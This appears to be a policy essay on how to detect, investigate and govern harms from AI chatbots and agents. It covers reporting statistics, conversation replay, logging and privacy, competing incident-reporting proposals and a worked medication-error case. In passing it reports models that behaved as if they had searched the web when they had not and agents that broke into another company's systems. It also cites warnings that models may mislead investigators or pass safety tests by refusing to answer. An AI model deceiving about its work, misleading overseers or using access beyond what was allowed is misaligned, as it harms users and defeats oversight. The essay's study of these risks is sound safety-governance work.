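The 38.3% does not estimate the share of harms to users that people catch. Only 14.5% of the serious incidents studied closely involved bad answers or faulty content filters. The rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments. All the incidents came from one company, and the figures leave out any that nobody noticed.

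### A count of people in distress is not a count of harms

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* points out.

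OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers. Suppose one million of 800 million users are planning suicide, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.2 million people, about 400,000 of them by mistake. If the rate of mistakes rose to 0.1%, the total would rise to about 1.6 million, even though no more people were planning suicide.

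Even a perfect count would not show what effect ChatGPT had on these people. Some were probably planning suicide before they opened the app. The chatbot may have made matters worse for some users and persuaded others to seek help. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know what happened to people afterwards and what would have happened if they had used a different version or no chatbot.

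OpenAI also measured how often the model's replies fell short of its guidelines, a problem engineers can fix more directly. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 and other new safeguards had cut the rate of such replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. However, when clinicians judged whether replies to people in distress were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A reply can also meet the guidelines without keeping the user safe.

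### When one version has three times the rate

Comparing versions of a model can help engineers find out whether a change caused harm. In a hypothetical case, a developer receives reports of the same serious harm from users of two versions.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 30 |
| User-weeks | 100 million | 25 million |
| Reports per million user-weeks | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Version B has fewer reports but three times the rate:

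rate ratio = (30 / 25) ÷ (40 / 100) = 3.0

The 95% interval depends on the number of reports for each version:

3.0 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/30)) ≈ 1.9 to 4.8

The developer knows how much people used each version, so it can compare reports per user-week. Regulators cannot do this with the ratios they calculate from drug reports. The interval excludes 1.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between versions. But the interval doesn't account for differences in who used each version or how readily they reported harm, and either could produce the same figures even if version B were no more dangerous.

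| Explanation | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Press coverage. Both versions harm four people per million user-weeks, but news stories about B prompt more of them to report it. | 400 people harmed, of whom 10% report it: 40 reports | 100 people harmed, of whom 30% report it: 30 reports |
| Different users. The harm affects only teenagers, who file four reports per million user-weeks on either version. | Teenagers account for 10% of use: 40 reports | Teenagers account for 30% of use: 30 reports |

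The same distortions can hide a real difference if version B's users are less vulnerable or less likely to report. Duplicate reports can also distort the ratio. If ten of B's 30 reports are duplicates, removing them lowers the ratio to 2.0.

Duplicate reports of an incident can be hard to recognise. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the AI Incident Database, in which a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. One headline mentioned 54 workers who needed treatment, and another mentioned 24 who went to hospital. The database's editors link such reports by hand. The researchers built software that suggests likely matches, which did much better when it compared full descriptions as well as headlines.

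### Replaying the same conversation on both versions

Replaying saved conversations removes the differences between users, because both versions of the model respond to the same messages. An engineer cuts off a saved conversation after one of the user's messages and has each version write the next reply. Graders who don't know which version wrote each reply then mark the harmful ones. Because a model can answer the same message differently each time, the engineer has to repeat this many times.

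Suppose she replays the 70 reported conversations, has each version write 100 replies to each one, and the graders find that 2% of version A's replies are harmful and 6% of version B's. Press coverage and a different mix of users cannot explain that gap. She should still check that it does not come from a few conversations. She also needs reported conversations that took place with each version, because the model's earlier replies may have steered a conversation towards the harm.

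OpenAI has used replay to predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour across several GPT-5 models. When the rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, replay had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

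Replay badly underestimated how often some models used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched the web. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the live service. If they had reproduced the live service perfectly, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. An engineer who replays conversations without the right tools and settings could therefore wrongly rule out the version at fault.

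Replay can also miss harms that are rare or develop slowly. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, so the engineer has to concentrate on conversations like those in the reports. OpenAI replayed only the next reply, and its graders judged that reply alone. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the predictions, but the lawsuits over chatbots describe relationships that developed over months. Even when replay shows that version B writes more harmful replies, it can't show whether those replies injured anyone.

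AI agents are harder to replay because a saved conversation does not preserve the websites and files the agent used. Running an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to find. OpenAI's researchers instead had another model simulate the tools, with access to copies of the code and records of earlier responses. When a judge model compared a real run with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

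### Comparing people instead of replies

A staggered release can show how a new version affects people as well as what it writes. The developer gives version B to a random group of users and keeps everyone else on version A for a while. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in age, health and other respects, and general news about chatbots reaches both. If the developer has 500 million weekly users, giving version B to 5% of them for one week produces 25 million user-weeks of use. At the rates in the example, about 30 reports would come from users of version B and 190 from users of version A. If everyone had received version B, there would have been about 600 reports.

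The reports would take longer than a week to arrive, so the developer would have to wait before expanding the release. It would also have to measure harm and not just how often users return, a metric that misled OpenAI in its trial of GPT-4o. News stories that named version B could still distort the reports if users knew which version they had.

If everyone has already chosen a version, researchers can instead compare each user of version B with a user of version A who is of similar age, lives in the same country, and uses the chatbot about as much for similar purposes. This would remove the false signal in the teenage example, because researchers would compare teenagers on version B with teenagers on version A. But people who choose to keep an older model may be more attached to it or more isolated, and the developer's records may not show this. Researchers can also compare the same people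 before and after an update, as long as they allow for other changes over that time.

These methods work best together. If a staggered release showed more injuries with version B, and version B also gave more harmful replies when the same messages were replayed, engineers would have good reason to blame the update. They could then look for the cause by changing one part of the system at a time and replaying the conversations.

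### The records that investigators need

Little of this is possible without four kinds of record.

- Version identifiers have to cover system prompts, filters and settings as well as the model's weights. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights had not changed at all. If version B arrived as an unannounced update under the same name as version A, the developer would see 70 reports in 125 million user-weeks. The overall rate would rise only from 0.4 to 0.56 per million, which would hide the fact that it had tripled for users of the update.
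- Logs have to include the conversation, the tools an agent used and the permissions it had. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that evidence may be split among developers, cloud companies and deployers, so an investigator may need logs from all of them.
- Usage figures have to show how much people used each version, preferably by country, age group and product. A worldwide total would not reveal the difference in teenage use.
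- A common form would let analysts combine reports from a school, a hospital and a company. It should record the date, product, version if known, harm, and whether the reporter has seen the conversation. A case number would help analysts find duplicates.

Companies also have to keep logs long enough for reports to arrive. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have had much less evidence when it finally noticed its model's false tip to the police. Frequent changes to prompts and settings can also make even a correct version label misleading. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of bad behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came between models.

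### The cost to privacy

Logs useful for finding harm contain some of the most private things people write. A thief, a court or a curious employee could read them and learn about someone's suicidal thoughts, affairs or illness. People who know that a company keeps their conversations may also stop asking for help. Removing names does not solve the privacy problem, because a message that mentions a rare disease, a small town and a particular job can still identify someone.

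But strict privacy rules make faults harder to find. The limits that hampered Anthropic's engineers in 2025 applied particularly to conversations users had not submitted as feedback, according to the company's explanation, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*.

One compromise is to keep a small random sample of conversations for a few months and delete the rest sooner. A 1% sample would contain millions of conversations, enough to replay common faults. But it would miss about 99% of the conversations that people later report, so the company would also need to preserve each reported conversation as soon as the report arrives. A report button could do this by asking the user for permission to keep the whole exchange, along with the model version and settings, without storing everyone else's conversations.

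Outside researchers can also study logs without removing them from the developer's systems. A researcher could send the developer a test to run in a secure system and receive only the totals. Williams and colleagues published only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons. The company would still hold sensitive data, and someone would need to check that the test had run on the right conversations. Publishing totals only for large groups would reduce the risk of identifying someone, but could hide a harm confined to a small community.

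Requiring consent protects privacy but can bias the results. OpenAI's replay study used only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may well use temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, so a harm could be more common in those chats than in the sample.

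WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that volunteers agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that these chats may not represent sensitive uses, and that people use chatbots differently now. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of the conversations, the results correctly predicted about 64% of the time which of two models would behave better. The estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat is therefore useful for finding faults worth investigating, but it is poor evidence that a small difference between two versions is real.

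### A reporting system with two tiers

Gailmard and colleagues propose a system for collecting reports of harm from AI, based on a review of 21 studies of American reporting systems and a comparison of 11 such systems. Developers would have to report certain severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Deployers, users and others could report less severe harms voluntarily. The list of required reports would start short, so that serious reports were not lost among trivial ones, and officials would revise it as they learned more.

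A safe harbour would protect companies that reported promptly and openly, unless they had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. Companies could also receive pooled data from the rest of the industry in return for reporting. Agencies would share reports with one another, and outside researchers would have access to anonymised data. Failures in AI medical devices would be reported through the FDA's existing system to avoid duplication.

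This design should bring in more reports, including some from clinicians and teachers. But the compulsory tier depends on developers, who often don't know that a user was injured, and the voluntary tier could suffer from the same under-reporting as drug monitoring. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that people can report only events they recognise, and that reports cannot show the size of a risk without usage figures. In the example, their system could collect all 70 reports but could not calculate the ratio of 3.0 unless the developer supplied the user-weeks. Concentrating on a few severe events might also draw attention away from existing harms such as bias.

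### Monitoring AI harms like diseases

Public health agencies often have to act before they have a reliable count of cases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, suggest treating AI harms in a similar way. Analysts would adjust the number of incidents for late reports, press attention and the amount of use. Experts would then place each kind of harm in one of six phases:

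1. Nobody has recorded a case.
2. Cases are rare.
3. Cases are growing faster than use, without effective safeguards.
4. Cases have settled at a high rate, without effective safeguards.
5. Cases continue, but safeguards have reduced their rate and severity.
6. Cases are rare because safeguards work.

A fast-growing harm might justify compulsory reporting or audits, while a rare one might need only closer monitoring. Officials could choose between these responses without knowing the harm's exact rate.

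Driverless cars offered a way to test the method, because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared those collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on the press. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The researchers' rules assigned the same phase to both sources in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Adjusting press reports with statistics therefore did not recover what the compulsory reports showed.

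The researchers conclude that people who understand the technology should decide the phase, using the statistics as one source of evidence. They tried this themselves, using the incident reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise left. This was a weak test because the history was already well known and no independent panel took part.

For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, the researchers had no record of use, so they estimated it from how many people had bookmarked the main deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Their rules placed the most recent period in the phase where safeguards had reduced the harm, but they overrode this result because they knew of no outside measure that had lastingly lowered the risk. They may well have been right, but the override shows how much a phase can depend on the judgement of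 whoever assigns it.

Mengesha and colleagues, who also borrow methods from public health, advise analysts to give no answer if plausible estimates of harm or use differ by more than a factor of 100. For chatbots, developers' counts of user-weeks would measure use far better than bookmarks. With those counts, a panel might establish that self-harm linked to chatbots was growing faster than chatbot use. Investigators would still need the conversations to find out whether version B was responsible.

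## Who should receive reports, investigate, and order repairs?

Even if investigators can show that version B is responsible, somebody has to get the developer to repair it and check that the repair works. An institution for AI harms would need to receive reports in confidence, investigate causes, order repairs, check the results and pass the lessons to other developers. A single agency could do all five, but people would then be reporting their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The main proposals divide these tasks differently, and most focus on catastrophes or on AI agents that break into other companies' systems.

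### The main proposals

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends three reporting channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, while the public, journalists and watchdog groups would use a third channel. The federal government would set minimum requirements that agencies could adapt to their own fields, and a new independent agency would investigate significant incidents. CSET wants all three channels because each misses something on its own. In healthcare, for example, it found that voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

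GovAI published its proposal in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an action to the AI agent responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
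6. Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, has drafted an industry proposal called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited public comments on it. Members would report cases in which an AI system entered another party's system without permission or exposed confidential information, as well as certain near misses. They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on the repair within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). A company would have to report an attack even if it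 had believed its agent was in a simulation.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Developers would have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Unlike the state laws, the act counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt. In September the bill was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

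*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that each developer write an argument, before release, that its model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. This definition would include many near misses without anyone having to list them in advance.

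| Proposal | Receives reports | Investigates | Can order a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | An independent outside body | A new independent agency | The investigators would only make recommendations |
| GovAI | Government | Independent investigators | Developers would have to plan repairs, and somebody would follow up |
| SAFE | An industry exchange | The exchange and its members | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary | Nobody with power to demand evidence | The Secretary of Commerce, but only to prevent an imminent catastrophe |
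| Ortega | A government agency | The same agency | The same agency |

### Where reports should go

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep reports confidential from the public, but state attorneys general could choose to receive them. The same officials could sue developers that broke the bill's transparency and reporting rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day. NASA's reporting system for pilots takes nearly the opposite approach.

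The bill would also let the public report critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public, so officials could miss injuries that only families and doctors know about.

SAFE would keep reports away from regulators, but Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE's members have a commercial interest in what it decides. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina once reported himself to NASA after flying into restricted airspace, and he trusted the system partly because NASA was a public body with no enforcement power and no commercial stake. He would let industry keep building SAFE, but give public institutions a role in defining incidents and distributing anonymised lessons.

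A public body with no power to punish seems the best recipient for reports of near misses and reports from individuals. Reports of deaths and serious injuries should also go to a regulator, because someone may need to act that day. NASA makes a similar exception for accidents and crimes. But a trusted recipient doesn't guarantee participation, as the American railroads showed, so the law should also require reports of serious incidents.

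### An investigator with access to the evidence

An investigator's access to an AI system limits what she can conclude about it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) follows one incident from three positions. The developer can examine the model itself, the deployer can see part of the system, and an outside regulator can see only its inputs and outputs. The regulator might establish that a chatbot gives dangerous answers but be unable to tell whether its training or its system prompt causes them.

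Investigators therefore need records that companies kept before anyone knew there was a problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping logs, tool records and system documentation, and SAFE's members would also preserve an agent's credentials. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compares the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does. The company under investigation would usually hold these records, so somebody needs the power to demand them.

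Investigators also can't rely on a model's explanations of its own behaviour. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that no method reliably minimises this problem.

The FRONTIER Act would not give the Under Secretary power to subpoena documents or witnesses, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, who could see unredacted records and speak to staff, but this rule would cover only about five companies.

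In the European Union, companies investigate their own serious incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act doesn't specifically require providers of AI systems to report their findings, though the Code of Practice asks more of developers of the most powerful models. Authorities also have extensive investigative powers. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the EU's independent scientific panel can only raise concerns, because it can't compel access itself.

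An investigating body also needs a law that protects it from being dissolved. In 2022 the United States created a Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB, which investigated a major intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The board was based on an executive order and could not compel evidence. The government dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of another investigation. An AI board without its own statute could end the same way, especially if its findings embarrassed the government or a powerful company.

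### Orders, and proof that the repair works

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

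These safeguards suit an order that could shut down a company's main product. But the bill sets the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the state laws, so harm spread across separate conversations would probably never meet them. An institution for ordinary harms needs the power to order smaller changes, such as restoring an earlier version or switching off one feature.

The EU has broader power, but it is less certain when officials will use it. The AI Act requires authorities to respond to serious incidents involving high-risk systems, for example with a recall. For general-purpose models, it leaves the response to the European Commission's discretion.

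An FAA directive can require an airline to replace a specific part. An order about a language model should usually require a result instead, because regulators can't know in advance which training method will work. The order should state the harm, the model versions covered, what the developer must do immediately, the deadline for a lasting repair, and the test that the repair must pass. It should also limit how much useful behaviour the model may lose, since a model could pass many safety tests by refusing to answer.

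Someone other than the developer should run that test. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would report at least every six months and recommend corrections, though only for catastrophic risks. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved unsafe, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction. This gives verifiers a reason to be thorough, but also to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

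### Passing the lesson to other developers

Six leading developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already share some safety information under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum, an industry body, reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how well the sharing works. Smaller developers are not part of the agreement.

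The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report to regulators. That is a good reason not to treat every technical discussion as an official notice. But a company should not be able to avoid reporting an injury by discussing it with its competitors first.

SAFE would go further and publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings where appropriate. Tests are especially valuable because other developers can run them on their own models without learning whose model failed. The recipient should keep some test cases private, though, so developers can't pass just by training on them.

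Accascina's rule for publication is "reports confidential, lessons public". Companies could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but would not make the final decision about what stays secret.

### Should an honest report protect the company?

A company that finds a serious fault can report it or stay silent. If it cares only about money, it will report the fault when:

cost of reporting < q × cost if others find out

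Suppose q, the chance that others find out, is 10%, and discovery would cost the company $100 million in damages, penalties and lost customers. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $10 million. If reporting would cost $15 million, mostly because injured people could use the report in court, the company stays silent. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $8 million would change its decision. So would an additional $100 million penalty for concealment, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $20 million.

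The same calculation supports critics who say a safe harbour would excuse companies that disclose only when caught. Once outsiders know about the fault, q is close to 100% and staying silent would cost the company about $100 million. It would report without any protection, so the public would gain nothing by protecting it.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A safe harbour limited to reports made before the victim went public would have covered OpenAI only if it had told the authorities privately before 16 July.

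Pilots also have a stronger reason to report than AI companies do. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's article, points out that air traffic controllers can see a pilot's mistake on radar. Outsiders can rarely see what happens inside an AI company, so q is lower. Inspections, compulsory logs and protection for employees who speak up would raise q. The FRONTIER Act lets employees report incidents but, unlike an earlier draft, does not protect them from losing their jobs for it.

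The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) opposes a "blanket safe harbor" for severe harms and wants liability to reinforce developers' other duties. Injured people also need compensation, even when the company has been candid. *Beyond Training*, however, cites the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability, as aviation does. SAFE offers no formal safe harbour. Its organisers are relying on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing information.

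A middle course would protect the report but not the facts in it. Suppose a developer reports that it skipped a test of medical advice to meet a launch date. Someone injured by the advice could not use the report in court, and a regulator could not base a penalty on it. But the injured person's lawyer could still obtain emails about the launch, question the engineers and examine the conversation with the AI. The ban on using NTSB reports in lawsuits works similarly, since people suing after a crash can still hire experts to examine the aircraft.

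This compromise would still make some lawsuits harder, because the report may contain the clearest explanation of what went wrong. Companies might also put every damaging analysis into the protected report and refuse to hand it over. To prevent that, the law should not protect logs, emails, test results or anything else the company would have produced anyway. It should also require the company to tell injured people what happened when it can identify them, since they can't ask for evidence about an incident they don't know about.

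The protection should apply only if the company reports on time, leaves out nothing important and cooperates with investigators. Cruise would not qualify, because its crash reports arrived on time but omitted the dragging. Protection also should not excuse a company from obeying a corrective order or compensating victims. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* similarly combines a safe harbour with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. In the example, with both the safe harbour and the penalties, reporting would cost the company $8 million and silence $20 million, leaving a wide margin for error in either estimate.

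Nobody has shown that this would work for AI companies, so it makes sense to run a pilot first, as GovAI suggests. The pilot should count how many reports describe faults that officials would not otherwise have known about. Including incidents already in the news would overstate how useful the safe harbour was.

### Other objections

Near misses could produce far more reports than officials can read. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so 100 serious AI incidents a year could come with up to 30,000 near misses. The Frontier Model Forum would therefore keep compulsory reporting narrow and leave near misses to voluntary sharing. Arnold and Llerena prefer broad but light reporting that covers anything likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks. They would accept periodic summaries for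 less urgent events. Their approach is better at finding unfamiliar faults, if analysts group reports by suspected cause instead of investigating each one separately.

In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that sweeping reporting requirements could burden companies, produce little useful information and invite lawsuits. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit, replies that a company that learns from reports can show a court that it acted responsibly. That helps only companies that act on what they learn, because a record of 20 reports and no repairs would help the people suing.

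Industry could also gain too much influence over the institution. Wei and Heim note that the FAA's voluntary programmes depend on a very close relationship with airlines, and that a similar relationship in AI might raise fears of regulatory capture. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent and have Congress's auditors check on them every year. But verifiers would have so few potential clients that losing one could ruin them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. Alternatively, the authority could assign verifiers and pay them from a common fee.

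Leaked security reports could help attackers. The recipient should store technical details separately, restrict who can read them, and delay publication until developers have had time to make repairs, as software researchers do. But secrecy can also protect a company's reputation while harming the public. Accascina proposes that any exception to publication be narrow, reviewable and temporary. A warning that a chatbot gives wrong drug doses would hardly help attackers, so the recipient should not delay publishing it.

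The cost to small developers depends mostly on what the law requires of them. The FRONTIER Act would impose its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Any developer of a frontier model would have to report critical incidents, but the bill itself requires only a few basic facts. Exempting small companies altogether would be risky, because a cheap model can still give dangerous advice to many people. Matias and Zhang would instead make reporting cheaper and judge an AI system's risk by what it can do and where people use it, as well as by the computing power behind it.

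A corrective order could stop companies from offering a faulty version of an open-weight model, but it could not stop people from running private copies. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover only what the developer itself does with the model, not what other companies do with it. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If private copies were used this way, the institution could only warn people and help them defend their systems.

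A company that operates in many countries could face different forms, deadlines and definitions for the same event. Even within the US government, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements. The FRONTIER Act would replace the states' reporting rules for frontier developers with a federal rule. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal duties, the Act's ban on state rules might survive, leaving no reporting duty.

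A common form would reduce the burden of reporting without requiring every country to adopt the same law. European and international standards bodies are considering building on the OECD's reporting framework, according to *When it comes to AI incidents*, though the framework still lacks information that security teams need. Confidentiality agreements would let governments exchange reports, and Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act already allows such agreements with countries outside the EU.

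### Dangerous medication advice, from first report to repair

In a hypothetical case, a developer updates its chatbot to make it better at planning people's days. People who take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis usually do so once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. When users ask for a timetable of all their medicines, the new version sometimes lists methotrexate daily. Each week 20,000 people ask for a timetable that includes the drug, and one in 500 gets the error. A quarter of those 40 people follow the timetable, so the update poisons ten people a week.

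Neither SAFE nor the FRONTIER Act would require a report, because no agent has broken into anything and no single incident has injured more than 50 people. CSET's channel for public reports would accept one. The table shows how an institution with all five functions could handle the report.

| Day | What happens | Deadline | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer releases the update | None | None needed |
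| 20 | A hospital pharmacist reports two patients to the confidential recipient, which tells the developer and the regulator | Same day | Drug monitoring for the report, aviation for the recipient |
| 23 | The developer hands over the conversations, with the patients' consent, and usage figures for each version | 3 days after notice | Litigation, where courts can compel evidence |
| 27 | The recipient's analysts confirm a signal | 7 days after the report | Drug monitoring |
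| 28 | The regulator has the developer restore the old version, and the recipient warns other developers | 1 day after the signal | Aviation for the order, vulnerability disclosure for the warning |
| 42 | Companies that built products on the model finish switching to the old version | 14 days after the order | Aviation |
| 58 | An independent investigator reports the cause | 30 days after the order | Aviation |
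| 110 | The developer submits a repaired version | 90 days after notice | Vulnerability disclosure |
| 124 | Independent testers decide whether the repair works | 14 days after submission | No full precedent |
| 138 | The recipient publishes the cause and some of the test cases | 14 days after the decision | Vulnerability disclosure |

To confirm the signal, analysts ask each version for 5,000 timetables. The new version makes about ten errors and the old one makes none. This justifies restoring the old version, even though nobody knows why the new one fails. The investigator later finds that training had rewarded timetables that looked the same every day. The developer's explanation to her is protected, but the poisoned patients can still use their own conversations and the training records in court.

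By day 28 the update has poisoned 40 people. If a fifth of the harm comes through other companies' products, four more people are poisoned before those companies switch, which brings the total to 44. Without the order to restore the old version, the total would reach about 177 by day 124. But about 29 of the 44 are poisoned before the pharmacist's report, when no deadline has started. Finding the harm a week sooner would spare ten people, but none of this chatbot's users would benefit if the final lesson were published a week sooner.

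Suppose the order requires an error rate below one in 50,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 150,000 timetables without an error to be reasonably sure that the new version meets it. At that rate, the chatbot's errors would still poison about five people a year, so the regulator would have to decide whether the limit was strict enough. Testers should vary the wording and language, include other weekly medicines, and try other companies' products built on the model. They should also check that the chatbot still helps people with ordinary timetables.

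None of the four older systems has had to check a repair like this. Driverless cars are the closest comparison, but a general-purpose model has many tasks rather than one main one, and its developer may change it again within weeks. The testers would therefore have to repeat the methotrexate test on every later version, and a failure would reopen the case.
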